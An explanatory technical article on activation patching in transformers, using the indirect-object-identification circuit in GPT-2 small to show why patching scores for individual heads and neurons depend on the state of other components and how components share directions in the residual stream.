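# Why Model Components Are Not Independent in Activation Patching

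## Activation patching and the residual stream

Activation patching is a method for finding which internal parts of a neural network matter for a given behaviour. A researcher runs the network on one input, replaces one of its internal values (an activation) with the value that the same part produced on another input, and lets the rest of the computation continue. If the output changes a lot, the researcher counts that part as important. The method belongs to mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to work out what procedures a trained network carries out. It is also called causal tracing, interchange intervention and resample ablation. Researchers mostly apply it to transformers, the architecture behind today's large language models.

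### What a transformer computes

A language model takes in text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and scores every token in its vocabulary as a candidate for the next one. The softmax function turns these scores, called logits, into probabilities. Between input and output, a transformer keeps one vector at each token position. The vector starts as the embedding, which is the sum of a learned vector for the token and another for its position, and a stack of layers then adds to it. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this running total the residual stream and compares it to a communication channel, because it does no processing of its own and the layers exchange information only through it.

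Each layer has attention heads and an MLP. An attention head moves information between positions. It computes a query vector from the stream at the position where it will write, and a key and a value vector at that position and every earlier one. A softmax over the dot products of the query with the keys gives weights that add up to one, and the head "attends" to the positions with large weights. The head uses these weights to average the values, multiplies the result by an output matrix and adds the product to the stream. GPT-2 small, the model in most of the examples below, has 12 layers of 12 heads and a stream of 768 dimensions. Each head works in only 64 dimensions, so it reads from and writes to a small part of the stream.

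An MLP (multilayer perceptron) layer works on each position separately. It multiplies the stream by a matrix to get the inputs to a set of neurons, typically four times as many as the stream has dimensions. It then applies a nonlinear function to each input and adds a weighted combination of the results back to the stream.

To read, in the vocabulary of the field, is to take input from the stream through a fixed weight matrix, and to write is to add a vector to it. Since components change the stream only by adding, its value at a given position after layer $\ell$ is a plain sum:

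$$x_\ell = e + \sum_{k=0}^{\ell}\Big(\sum_{i} h_{k,i} + m_k\Big)$$

Here $e$ is the embedding, $h_{k,i}$ is the vector that head $i$ of layer $k$ wrote at this position, and $m_k$ is what the MLP layer wrote. In GPT-2, the heads of a layer write to the stream before the MLP layer reads it. After the last layer, the sum has 157 terms, leaving bias terms aside: the embedding, 144 heads and 12 MLP layers. Each component reads only the sum of the terms written so far, not the separate terms.

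The attention heads in a layer run in parallel on the same input, and their outputs add up. Elhage and colleagues are right to describe the heads as independent and additive in this sense, but the heads' effects on the model's answer don't necessarily add up.

The network also applies layer normalisation before each read. This subtracts the mean of the vector's entries, divides by their standard deviation, and applies a learned scale and shift, which keeps the inputs to every component at a similar size. Because the divisor depends on the whole vector, a large write by one component usually shrinks what later components receive from all the others. Elhage and colleagues leave layer normalisation out of their equations because they can merge it into the neighbouring weights, up to a variable scaling. After the last layer, the network normalises once more, and a matrix called the unembedding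 turns the stream at the last position into logits.

### One patching run

The standard example is indirect object identification (IOI), a small grammatical task. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) tested GPT-2 small on unfinished sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", where the right next word is "Mary". Mary is the indirect object, and John, whose name appears twice, is the subject. A simple way to solve the task is to rule out the repeated name and output the other one.

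Their main measure was the logit difference, the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John". It averaged 3.56 over 100,000 sentences, and the right name had the higher logit in 99.3 per cent of them. A difference of 3.56 means the model gives the right name about 35 times the probability of the wrong one.

A patching experiment needs a second input that differs from the first in the thing under study and in as little else as possible. Wang and colleagues kept the sentence's grammar but replaced its names with three unrelated random ones, as in "When Alice and Bob went to the store, Carol gave a drink to". They call the distribution of such sentences pABC. Because no name repeats, these sentences have no single right answer. The original sentence is the clean input, and the altered one is the corrupted input. On the corrupted input, the difference between "Mary" and "John" should average about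 zero, because neither name occurs in it.

Noising, with one attention head as the node under test, goes like this:

1. Run the model on the corrupted sentence and store the head's output.
2. Run the model on the clean sentence. As far as the chosen head, everything proceeds as in an ordinary run.
3. At the chosen head, throw away the fresh output and add the stored one to the stream. The stream is now $x_{\text{clean}} - h_{\text{clean}} + h_{\text{corrupted}}$, and every other term in it so far is still clean.
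4. Let all later components compute their outputs afresh from the altered stream.
5. Take the logit difference at the last position and compare it with that of the untouched clean run.

To map the whole model, a researcher repeats this for all 144 heads. The two sentences must have the same number of tokens so that their positions line up, which is why Wang and colleagues used only single-token names.

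Denoising swaps the roles of the inputs. The researcher stores the head's output on the clean sentence, inserts it while running the model on the Carol sentence, and measures how much of the preference for "Mary" returns. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) explain in *How to use and interpret activation patching* that noising tests whether the clean activation is necessary for the behaviour, while denoising tests whether it is sufficient to restore the behaviour. They stress that the two procedures are not symmetric and that neither result implies the other.

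To compare results across sentences, researchers put the logit difference (LD) on a common scale. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, define the normalised score for denoising as

$$R = \frac{LD_{\text{patched}} - LD_{\text{corrupted}}}{LD_{\text{clean}} - LD_{\text{corrupted}}}$$

so that 0 means no recovery and 1 means full recovery. If the clean difference is 3.6, the corrupted one 0, and denoising some head brings it to 0.9, the head scores 0.25. For noising, the matching figure is the share of the gap that the patch destroys. The scale has no hard ends: a patch can overshoot 1, and a head that works against the right answer scores below 0.

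Researchers prefer the logit difference to probability because, apart from the final normalisation, it measures the residual stream along a single direction. Each write therefore raises or lowers it by a definite amount, and a head that boosts all names equally leaves it unchanged. Probabilities also cannot fall below zero. On pABC sentences, Zhang and Nanda measured a probability of about 0.0005 for the original indirect object, so a head that pushes that name down further has almost no room to show its effect. They missed both of the heads known to do this when they used probability, but could still detect them with the logit difference. Heimersheim and Nanda point out that the logit difference can also mislead, because a patch that simply damages the model can lower the wrong name's logit and look like a recovery. They advise looking at the two logits separately as well.

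### The IOI circuit

Wang and colleagues traced the behaviour to 26 of the 144 heads, which they sorted into seven groups. They worked backwards from the logits, mainly with path patching, a finer version of activation patching in which a changed output reaches later components only along chosen routes. In the labels below, 9.6 is head 6 of layer 9, counting from zero.

| Group | Heads | What they do in the example sentence |
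|---|---|---|
| Duplicate token | 0.1, 0.10, 3.0 | At the second "John", attend to the first one and write that the name is a repeat, and where it stood before |
| Previous token | 2.2, 4.11 | Copy information about the first "John" to the next token, "went" |
| Induction | 5.5, 5.8, 5.9, 6.9 | At the second "John", attend to "went" and so supply the repeat signal by another route |
| S-inhibition | 7.3, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10 | At the last position, attend to the second "John" and turn the name movers' attention away from that name |
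| Name mover | 9.6, 9.9, 10.0 | At the last position, attend to "Mary" and copy the name to the output |
| Negative name mover | 10.7, 11.10 | Attend to names in the same way but write against them, which lowers the score of "Mary" |
| Backup name mover | 9.0, 9.7, 10.1, 10.2, 10.6, 10.10, 11.2, 11.9 | Do little of the name movers' work in the intact model, and take on part of it if a researcher removes them |

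The S-inhibition heads are a good first example of patching because researchers have tested them by both noising and denoising. Wang and colleagues replaced the outputs of all four heads at once with outputs from a sentence in which Mary does the giving and "John" is the right answer. The logit difference went from 3.55 to −3.16, so the model favoured "John" almost as strongly as it had favoured "Mary". Zhang and Nanda restored the clean activations of the same four heads in the altered sentence and got a normalised score of 1.04. For this pair of sentences, the four heads account for practically the whole effect under both methods.

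Which heads patching finds can depend on the pair of prompts. When Zhang and Nanda altered only the second "John" and patched heads one at a time, only one of the three name movers met their threshold of an effect two standard deviations from the mean. When they instead corrupted the two names in the first clause, nearly every variant of the method found all three. This is probably because the corruptions trace different information, since the first changes which name is repeated and the second changes the names themselves. Heimersheim and Nanda make the general point that patching can only find components that deal with the difference between the two inputs. A component that handles something both inputs share will score near zero, however much the model depends on it.

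The circuit, found in 2022, does not fully explain the task. When Wang and colleagues replaced every head outside it with that head's average over pABC sentences, 87 per cent of the logit difference remained. But when they searched for sets of heads whose removal would affect the circuit and the full model differently, they found some that put the two logit differences as much as 3.09 apart, nearly the size of the original logit difference. They also left MLP layers out of the circuit, though the model could no longer do the task when they removed every MLP layer after the first.

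It is still the main test case. Vaidvanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, call it the nearest thing to ground truth in a realistic language model and the most common benchmark for methods that locate components. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) uses it as an outside check on results from much larger models because other people had already settled which head does what. *Same behavior, different mechanism* (2026) compares how GPT-2 small and five models of the same design, trained from different random seeds, do the task. *Sparse Internal Control of Language Models* (2026) uses the same sentence form and logit difference. A known answer is very useful for testing methods, but relying on this test case means that much of the evidence on how nodes depend on one another, a good part of it still in preprints, comes from one task in a model of 124 million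 parameters.

### The usual reading of a patching score

A sweep over the heads gives 144 numbers. Researchers usually rank the heads by these numbers and treat each number as that head's contribution to the behaviour. Vaidvanathan and colleagues report that the field's standard practice is to treat the change in output as the component's causal contribution, then choose and evaluate circuits on that basis.

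An activation patching score measures the effect of one node given one particular state of the others. In a noising run, the embedding, all earlier components and the other heads in the same layer keep their values from the clean sentence, while later components respond to a mixture of clean and corrupted activations. In a denoising run, the embedding, earlier components and other heads in the layer have their values from the corrupted sentence instead. A researcher who calls the score the node's contribution, without mentioning the state of the other nodes, is assuming that the score would be the same in a different state.

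## What it would mean for nodes to be independent

Reading a patching score as a node's own contribution assumes that the nodes are independent. "Independent" can mean that a researcher can set one node without resetting the nodes before it or beside it, which is true of every transformer. It can also mean that the nodes' outputs are statistically unrelated across inputs, which is false, or that their effects on the output add up, which is true only in special cases. It's easy to go from the fact that heads run separately to treating their contributions as separate, without noticing that the meaning of "independent" has changed.

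### Three meanings of independence

Patching a head doesn't affect earlier components or the other heads in its layer, so a researcher can set that head's output without changing theirs. Later components may produce different outputs, but their weights stay the same.

Theorists of causation define an intervention in much the same way. They write an equation for each variable in terms of its direct causes. To intervene on a variable, they replace its equation with a fixed value and keep the other equations. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models* uses the example of a gas grill, where the knob sets the gas level, the gas level and the igniter determine the flame, and the flame cooks the meat. To find the effect of a low flame, we set the flame to "low" and work out the state of the meat, without changing the knob or the gas level.

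Modularity is the premise that one mechanism can change while the rest stay as they are, and philosophers disagree about how widely it holds. Cartwright (2001), in *Modularity*, argues against a version that requires each effect to have a cause of its own, so that it can vary separately from the others. In her example, the lever of a toaster breaks a circuit and also moves the toast rack. The rack is bolted to the lever, so nothing can move it separately while the toaster works as designed, yet the lever still causes it to move. She counts Hausman and Woodward (1999), in *Independence, invariance and the causal Markov condition*, among the defenders of modularity. They start from the idea that people can use causes to manipulate their effects, and they restated their case in reply to her in *Modularity and the Causal Markov Condition* (2004). A neural network is an easy case for the defenders,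 because the patching code can overwrite any activation and so gives every node a cause of its own. But when Vaidvanathan and colleagues write that interpretability research has implicitly assumed modularity, they mean the stronger claim that one can describe what a component does without mentioning the others.

Statistical independence fails because all the nodes compute from the same tokens. Name movers 9.6 and 9.9 both copy the indirect object, so when "Mary" becomes "Anna" both of their writes change. This correlation doesn't by itself spoil a patching experiment. If $X$ and $Y$ have a common cause and neither affects the other, then observing $X$ helps to predict $Y$, but setting $X$ from outside leaves $Y$ alone. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability* puts this as

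$$P(Y \mid X=x) \neq P(Y), \qquad P(Y \mid do(X=x)) = P(Y)$$

where $do$ marks a value that someone has set. Patching sets a value in this way, so it can separate a head's effect from that of a correlated neighbour. The cost is that the patched run combines values that ordinary inputs keep in step. If a researcher noises 9.6, then 9.9 still writes in favour of "Mary" while 9.6 contributes what it wrote for the sentence about Carol.

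If two nodes have additive effects, patching them together changes the output by the sum of the changes from patching each one alone. This holds if everything downstream is linear over the states in question, or if later components handle the two nodes separately. Vaidvanathan and colleagues found many cases of separate handling in Tracr models, which are transformers compiled from short programs. The compiler gives each program variable its own part of the residual stream. In 99 of 129 such models, every node they tested had the same effect, to within 0.00001, whether the rest of the network had clean or corrupted input. A patching method that does well on these models has therefore mostly been tested on nodes that don't interact.

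A trained transformer is different, because its layers multiply activations together and apply nonlinear functions to them. *Distributed Sparse Interventions in Language Models* (Ernst, Linhardt and colleagues, 2026) gives a minimal example, which copies a value $x$ into $a_2$ and $a_3$ and outputs their product, $x^2$. Adding $\delta_1$ to $x$ before the copying changes the output by $2x\delta_1 + \delta_1^2$, and adding $\delta_2$ to $a_2$ changes it by $x\delta_2$. Doing both changes the output by the sum of these amounts plus $\delta_1\delta_2$. With $x = 3$ and both additions equal to 1, the separate effects are 7 and 3, but the joint effect is 11. Attention contains products of this kind, since it multiplies queries by keys and attention weights by values.

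Ernst and colleagues also changed pairs of neurons from different layers of Llama 3.2 (3B) on an English-to-French translation task, and again the effects did not simply add. They took these pairs from the 16 neurons with the largest predicted effects on one task, so we can't tell from this result how common interactions are.

In the IOI circuit, the effects of replacing heads are far from additive. Vaidvanathan and colleagues replaced head outputs with their values from pABC sentences. Replacing the 26 circuit heads lowered the logit difference by 4.75, and replacing the other 118 lowered it by 1.44. If the effects were additive, replacing all 144 would lower it by 6.19. The actual drop was 3.68, which is smaller than the drop from replacing the circuit heads alone.

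Heimersheim and Nanda's rule of thumb that most patching effects are linear and additive when measured in logits fits a node's direct contribution to the answer. A patching score also includes the effects of changes the patch causes in later components, and the rule may not hold for those effects.

### From a score to a contribution

The usual inference goes from "patching node M changed the output by $e$" to "M contributes $e$ to the behaviour". It needs four premises:

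1. The patched value differs from the original only in the variable of interest.
2. The effect of the patch does not depend on the state of the other nodes.
3. Later nodes do not respond to the patch in a way that hides the effect or creates one.
4. The patched state is one the model could be in.

If the patched value differs in more than one respect, the researcher may credit the effect to the wrong variable. Suppose the clean sentence has "Mary and John" in its first clause and "John" as the giver, and the corrupted one changes the giver to "Mary". The right answer changes from "Mary" to "John" and also moves from the first name to the second, so a head with a high score may carry either the name or its position. Swapping the two names throughout, so that the sentence has "John and Mary" in its first clause and "Mary" as the giver, changes the answer's name but keeps its position. Heimersheim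 and Nanda list several such variants and what each one traces.

Medical trials have the same difficulty with placebo effects. Taking a pill may also make the patient feel cared for, which can itself help recovery. Cartwright points out that researchers usually give the control group a dummy treatment that should provide the same comfort, so that its effect cancels out, rather than look for a way to give the medicine without the comfort. In patching, a corrupted sentence that matches the clean one in all other respects cancels out the effects they share in the same way.

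If the effect depends on the other nodes, $e$ is correct for the run in which the researcher measured it and may be wrong for any other. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy concludes that, in a nonlinear system, a definition of causal effect has to include the background. The effect on $Y$ of changing $X$ from $x'$ to $x$ is then

$$Y_{do(x),\,B} - Y_{do(x'),\,B}$$

where $B$ stands for the values of the other causes of $Y$. Noising and denoising use different values of $B$, and the statement "M contributes $e$" leaves $B$ out.

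The encyclopedia also gives an example in which a response hides an effect. One gene complex produces a trait, and a second, normally inactive, produces it if the first stops working. Knocking out the first leaves the trait unchanged, even though the first was producing it. A geneticist can detect the first complex's role by holding the second inactive and then varying the first. Self-repair in transformers is similar, in that later components make up part of what a patch removed. A later node can also create an effect by responding to the patched value with an output that it produces in neither unpatched run.

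Excluding every later response would be wrong, though. The S-inhibition heads act by redirecting the attention of the name movers, so a score without later responses would miss most of what the S-inhibition heads do. A single patching score can't show which responses belong to the node's normal role, so the researcher has to decide which ones to include.

The last premise can fail even when every value in the patched run comes from a real sentence, because there may be no sentence that produces them all together. Later components then work on a residual stream unlike those they met in training, and the score measures how the network behaves under those unusual conditions. Heimersheim and Nanda recommend noising and denoising over setting activations to zero, partly because these methods tend to keep the model closer to its usual states, though not necessarily within them. Vaidvanathan and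 colleagues observe that no input produces the averages that Wang and colleagues substitute for the outputs of heads.

### Two nodes and one reader

A network with two nodes shows how misleading a score can be when effects depend on other nodes. Nodes A and B write along the same direction of the stream, and each writes 1 on the clean input and 0 on the corrupted input. Their sum, $s$, is 2 on the clean input and 0 on the corrupted one. A later component reads $s$ and outputs $\min(s, 1)$ in one version of the network and $\max(s-1, 0)$ in another.

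| Run | A | B | $s$ | Output with $\min(s,1)$ | Output with $\max(s-1,0)$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Clean, A noised | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Clean, A and B noised | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Corrupted | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Corrupted, A denoised | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Patching B gives the same results as patching A. With $\min(s,1)$, noising either node alone changes nothing, so a researcher who ranks nodes by noising would discard both. But noising both lowers the output from 1 to 0, and denoising either one then restores it to 1. With $\max(s-1,0)$, noising either node alone lowers the output from 1 to 0, so the two measured contributions add up to 2, though the output is only 1. Denoising either node alone restores nothing.

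Noising A and denoising B leave the network in the same state, with A at 0 and B at 1. Writing $Y(A,B)$ for the output, noising compares that state with the clean run and denoising compares it with the corrupted run, so the two scores must add up to the full gap:

$$[\,Y(1,1) - Y(0,1)\,] + [\,Y(0,1) - Y(0,0)\,] = Y(1,1) - Y(0,0) = 1$$

The gap splits into 0 and 1 with $\min(s,1)$, and into 1 and 0 with $\max(s-1,0)$. If the reader computed the linear function $s/2$ instead, each node would score 0.5 under both methods, and "A contributes half" would be a fair description.

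Both networks have the same A and give the same outputs on the two unpatched inputs. They differ only at $s = 1$, which neither input produces. If A and B also agree on every other input, $s = 1$ never occurs without a patch, and a single-node score measures only the network's behavior in that artificial state. If A and B differ on some inputs, the score also gives information about those inputs.

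An MLP layer could implement either reader. A neuron that has a bias of −1 and sets negative inputs to zero computes $\max(s-1,0)$. If it subtracts this value along the direction that holds $s$, the stream there becomes $s - \max(s-1,0) = \min(s,1)$.

Heimersheim and Nanda describe these two cases as OR and AND structures. The reader $\min(s,1)$ is an OR, since either node is enough for the output, and $\max(s-1,0)$ is an AND, since the output needs both. Denoising finds both inputs to an OR in one sweep, and noising finds both inputs to an AND. Heimersheim and Nanda expect ORs in real transformers among parallel components such as redundant backup heads, and ANDs where a later head depends on an earlier one. The two structures are a useful first guide, but Vaidvanathan and colleagues found relations between IOI heads that fit neither.

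Philosophers call the OR case overdetermination. Suppose Billy and Suzy throw rocks at a window at the same moment, and either rock alone would have broken it. The window still breaks if only one throw is changed, so a test that varies one cause at a time identifies neither throw as a cause. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes one remedy, which is to find the smallest set of variables that must change together to change the outcome, and count each member as a cause. In the OR network, that set is A and B.

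For the AND case, Heimersheim and Nanda invent a small circuit that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". A head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron in the next layer raises the score of "Prize" when both words are present. Noising identifies the embeddings of both words, the head and the neuron. Denoising identifies only the neuron, because restoring the head's output has no effect without "Peace", while the neuron's clean value already reflects both words. A denoising sweep can therefore find only the last node in a chain and miss the nodes that feed into it.

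Running both the noising and denoising sweeps catches a two-node OR or AND, but can miss a larger group. Suppose three nodes each write 1 on the clean input and 0 on the corrupted one, and a downstream component reads their sum $s$ and computes $\min(\max(s-1,0),1)$, so it outputs 1 only when at least two nodes write 1. Noising one node lowers $s$ from 3 to 2, and the output stays at 1. Denoising one node raises $s$ from 0 to 1, and the output stays at 0. All three nodes score zero in both sweeps, although together they produce the whole output. A researcher would have to patch at least two at once to see any effect.

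## How components share directions in the residual stream

In the example of two nodes and one reader, A and B wrote along the same direction, so the reader received only their sum. How often this happens in a trained transformer depends on how its components divide up the residual stream. GPT-2 small doesn't have enough dimensions for each head to write to its own, so some overlap is unavoidable. Its IOI circuit also includes heads that write the same information along the same direction. It is less clear how much overlap there is beyond the unavoidable minimum.

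### Why components have to share

A head's output matrix in GPT-2 small has 768 rows and 64 columns, so its rank is low compared with the stream's 768 dimensions. Whatever the head attends to, it writes a combination of those 64 columns, which always lies in the same 64-dimensional subspace. The query, key and value matrices also read from only 64 directions each, and any part of the stream perpendicular to those directions doesn't affect their outputs.

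The 12 heads of one layer could just fit in the residual stream without overlapping, because 12 × 64 = 768. But the model has 12 layers, so its 144 heads would need 9,216 dimensions to avoid overlapping. The heads therefore can't all write to mutually perpendicular subspaces, although any two of them still can.

A short calculation gives the minimum overlap. Let $P_i$ be the matrix that projects onto head $i$'s write subspace. The trace $\mathrm{tr}(P_iP_j)$ is 0 if two heads write to perpendicular subspaces and 64 if they write to the same one, so it works as a count of shared dimensions. For $N$ heads of $m$ dimensions each in a stream of $d$ dimensions,

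$$\sum_{i,j}\mathrm{tr}(P_iP_j) = \Big\|\sum_i P_i\Big\|_F^2 \;\ge\; \frac{(Nm)^2}{d}$$

The subscript $F$ marks the Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. The two sides are equal when the heads cover all $d$ dimensions evenly. After subtracting each head's overlap with itself, we find that two different heads in GPT-2 small must share at least 4.9 dimensions on average. Randomly oriented subspaces would share 64²/768, or about 5.3. Training can therefore affect which heads overlap, but it can't bring the average far below chance. However, the calculation counts all 64 directions equally, so a head that writes strongly along only a few of them could overlap less in practice.

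MLP neurons are even more crowded. GPT-2 small has 36,864 of them, and each writes along one fixed direction. That is 48 neurons for every dimension of the stream.

The model may also represent more features than it has dimensions. A feature is a property of the input, such as "this name has occurred before", that the model represents along some direction. At most 768 directions can be exactly perpendicular in a 768-dimensional space, but there is room for vastly more that are nearly perpendicular. Researchers call this way of packing features superposition. It introduces some error whenever a component reads a feature. If feature $j$ has strength $a_j$ along the unit vector $u_j$, reading along $u_1$ gives

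$$u_1\cdot x = a_1 + \sum_{j\neq 1} a_j\cos\theta_{1j}$$

where $\theta_{1j}$ is the angle between the two directions. Two random directions in 768 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.036 in size. If 20 other features are active at strength 1, the typical error is √(20/768), or about 0.16, which is small next to a signal of 1. With 500 active features it would be about 0.8. Superposition therefore works well only if a small fraction of the features are active at once.

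### Alignment between a writer and a reader

Elhage and colleagues proposed a measure of how well one head's write lines up with a later head's read. They called it the composition score:

$$C = \frac{\|RW\|_F}{\|R\|_F\,\|W\|_F}$$

Here $W$ is the product of the earlier head's output and value matrices, which turns what the head reads from the stream into what it adds. $R$ is a matrix the later head uses to read the stream. A head reads the stream to form queries, keys and values, so each pair of heads has three scores, for query, key and value composition. Dividing by the two norms removes the effect of the matrices' overall size, so $C$ lies between 0 and 1.

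Wang (2026), in *The Communication Map of a Transformer*, proves an identity that makes the score easier to interpret. (This is Richard Zhe Wang, not the Wang who led the IOI study.) Any matrix splits into perpendicular input directions, each with its own output direction and its own gain, or amplification. Let $p_k$ be the share of the reader's total squared gain on its $k$-th input direction, $q_\ell$ the share of the writer's on its $\ell$-th output direction, and $\theta_{k\ell}$ the angle between those directions. Then

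$$C^2 = \sum_{k,\ell} p_k\,q_\ell\cos^2\theta_{k\ell}$$

Both sets of shares add up to one, so $C^2$ is a weighted average of squared cosines. Suppose a writer has 90 per cent of its squared gain on direction $u_1$ and 10 per cent on $u_2$, while a reader has half of its squared gain on $u_1$ and half on $u_3$, and the three directions are perpendicular. Then $C^2$ is 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45. If the reader used $u_2$ and $u_3$ instead, $C^2$ would be 0.05. The two heads share one direction in both cases, but the score is much higher when most of the writer's squared gain is on that direction.

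The squared cosines between a unit vector and $d$ perpendicular axes add up to one, so a randomly oriented direction has an average squared cosine of $1/d$ with any fixed direction. The average of $C^2$ under random orientation is therefore also $1/d$, regardless of the gains. For GPT-2 small, where $d = 768$, this is about 0.0013.

Two heads that communicate through a narrow channel can score below this. If each head spreads its gain evenly over 64 directions, and the two share one of those directions exactly and are perpendicular in all the rest, their $C^2$ is 1/64², or about 0.0002, even though the later head receives everything the earlier one writes along the shared direction.

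The composition score compares a writer with a reader. In patching, it also matters whether two writers overlap, because the stream's value along a shared direction combines their contributions. Composition scores can't establish this, since two heads may both align well with the queries of name mover 9.9 and yet write to different directions among the 64 that those queries read. Measuring the overlap directly requires comparing the two heads' output matrices or projecting both heads' outputs onto the same direction.

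### Narrow channels in the IOI circuit

Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2024), in *Talking Heads*, first tried the composition score on whole heads of GPT-2 small, but pairs already known to interact didn't reliably score higher than random pairs. They then split each head's matrix into 64 pieces, each reading one direction and writing one direction. Scoring these pieces separately worked much better. One piece of S-inhibition head 8.6 scored five standard deviations above that head's average for composition with name mover 9.9, and the other S-inhibition heads showed a similar pattern. Duplicate-token head 3.0 composed with the S-inhibition heads mainly through two pieces. Merullo and colleagues found no comparably narrow channel for key composition between previous-token and induction heads.

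They also tested whether the model uses these channels by measuring how much more head 9.9 attends to "Mary" than to the first "John". Deleting the best-aligned piece of a single S-inhibition head generally reduced this difference by 7 to 14 per cent, though deleting the one in 7.3 had little effect. In another test, they replaced the whole output of head 8.10 with a multiple of one piece's write direction. Changing the multiple switched 9.9's attention between the first and second names in the sentence, regardless of which was the right answer, so the value along this one direction encodes which position to avoid.

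Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, give evidence that the S-inhibition heads write along a common direction. They used distributed alignment search (DAS), which trains a direction so that patching along it produces a desired change in the output. To find a direction for the order of the two names, they applied DAS to the residual stream at the last position after layer 8, between the S-inhibition heads and the name movers. They then ran the model on IOI sentences and took the dot product of every head's output with this direction. Only the S-inhibition heads' dot products depended on whether the indirect object came first or second.

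The trained direction has a cosine of 0.78 with the direction to which the name movers' attention is most sensitive, which Makelov and colleagues computed in another way. This is evidence that the trained direction is not just an artefact of training. They describe the position signal as written by four heads and read mainly by three, so when a researcher noises one S-inhibition head, the other three keep writing the same information along the same direction. This is the clearest evidence that components write along shared directions, and it comes from activations on real sentences as well as weights, but it covers only one variable at one point in one small model.

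They also looked for a part of the stream after layer 8 that doesn't affect the queries of later heads, and found none. The 36 heads in the last three layers have 2,304 query dimensions in total, which cover all 768 dimensions of the stream. So anything a head writes at that point can be read by at least one later head.

Two heads can also produce an answer jointly without writing along the same direction. Adhikari (2025), in *Emergence of Minimal Circuits for Indirect Object Identification in Attention-Only Transformers*, trained very small models on a symbolic version of IOI with six names. The stream had eight dimensions, and there were no MLP layers or normalisation. A one-layer model with a single head gave each of the two names in the sequence a probability of about a half. With two heads of four dimensions each, the model always chose the right name. The first head's output was closest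 to the sum of the two name vectors, and the second head's was closest to their difference. With $m$ for the right name and $j$ for the wrong one, the total is

$$(m+j)+(m-j)=2m$$

If $m$ and $j$ have equal lengths, their sum and difference are perpendicular. In this idealised version, the first head raises both names equally, so a sweep that used only the logit difference would miss it, even though the head helps put the right name ahead of the four names that don't occur in the sequence. The real heads don't separate this cleanly, because the second also writes partly along the sum. A model trained only on this task shows that heads can divide the work this way, but it is weak evidence of how common this is in language models.

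### Mapping a whole model

Wang computed the composition score for every possible pair of writer and reader, including single neurons, in seven models, without choosing a behaviour in advance. The largest model was Pythia-6.9B. For each pair of heads, he compared $C^2$ with its distribution under random orientation. In each model, between 70 and 89 per cent of head pairs, averaged over the three kinds of composition, were more than two standard deviations above or below the mean of that distribution.

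| Model | Key composition: above / below chance | Query composition: above / below chance | Value composition: above / below chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 55% / 34% | 61% / 27% | 25% / 65% |
| Pythia-6.9B | 84% / 4% | 50% / 10% | 31% / 50% |

Training therefore makes some writers and readers more aligned than chance and others less aligned. At initialisation, only 2 or 3 per cent of pairs were more than two standard deviations from chance on either side. In two Pythia models that Wang followed through training, 61 to 84 per cent of pairs were above chance for key and query composition within the first thousand steps, and none were below. Pairs below chance appeared only between steps 1,000 and 4,000.

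A score many standard deviations above chance need not mean a strong connection. If both heads spread their gain evenly over 64 directions, the standard deviation of $C^2$ would be about 2 per cent of its mean, so a value 4 per cent above the mean would be two standard deviations out and count as above chance. In GPT-2 small, the median key-composition pair among those above chance was 16 standard deviations out. With even gains, that would put $C^2$ only about a third above chance. Real heads have uneven gains, which make the spread wider and the percentage deviations larger, but we can't tell from the percentages alone how much two heads share.

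To test whether the map reflects what heads do, Wang kept only the exceptionally strong connections between GPT-2 small's heads and sorted the heads into groups. One group of 30 contained all five induction heads he had identified from their behaviour. He then gave the model 128 random tokens followed by a copy of them, and measured how much better it predicted the second block than the first. Fixing the outputs of all 30 heads at their averages removed 94.7 per cent of this improvement, compared with a median of 1.9 per cent for random sets of 30 heads with the same number in each layer. So a group found from weights alone contained nearly all the heads the model needs for copying.

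Wang also looked for directions that many components use. He pooled the query, key, value and output matrices of all heads with the embedding and unembedding matrices, and found the directions with the highest total alignment. From the top ten, he chose the two that carry the most information about position relative to tokens. He removed these two directions from the residual stream at the input of every layer and before the unembedding. This eliminated 82 to 96 per cent of the copying advantage in six models, while removing two random directions eliminated at most 3 per cent. He left out the seventh model because random removals also eliminated most of its copying.

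But the same deletion badly damaged ordinary prediction. The loss on natural text rose by 1.3 to 3.4 nats in the GPT-2 models and by 8.1 to 9.7 nats in the Pythia models. A rise of 8.6 nats, the figure for Pythia-6.9B, means that the model's typical probability for the right next token fell by a factor of more than 5,000. The two dimensions matter for copying, but in the Pythia models nearly everything else depends on them too. Other pairs can also have a large effect on copying. In GPT-2 small, deleting the two directions along which activations vary most removed 87 per cent of the copying advantage, compared with 92 per cent for Wang's pair, though it did more damage to ordinary text prediction.

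The experiment is good evidence that many functions rely on a few common directions. It doesn't show how many heads write along them on a given input, since many later components could depend on the output of a single head.

### Overlap between writers

Yamagiwa, Takase and Shimodaira (2026), in *Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel*, compared matrices of the same type, including output matrices with output matrices. They used the count of shared dimensions from the earlier calculation, $\mathrm{tr}(P_iP_j)$, which ignores gains. They see this as an advantage over the composition score, because a few directions with large gains can dominate that score and obscure the overlap of the other directions.

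Yamagiwa and colleagues found that in GPT-2 small, heads with the same role in the IOI task tend to overlap more than other heads. A randomly chosen pair with the same role has a larger overlap than a randomly chosen pair with different roles about 81 per cent of the time. This figure is an average over comparisons of query, key, value and output matrices, so some or most of the effect may come from what the heads read. Overlap is a poor way to identify heads with the same role, because such pairs are rare and many unrelated pairs overlap too. It scored 0.047 on a measure where perfect identification would score 1.

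Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, studied a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters, using a method that splits its weight matrices into simple parts. They found little sign of overlap beyond chance among several second-layer heads that attend to the previous token. Removing a single part of the query weights sharply reduced attention to recent tokens in all the heads that had attended to them strongly, so these heads share a mechanism for selecting which tokens to attend to.

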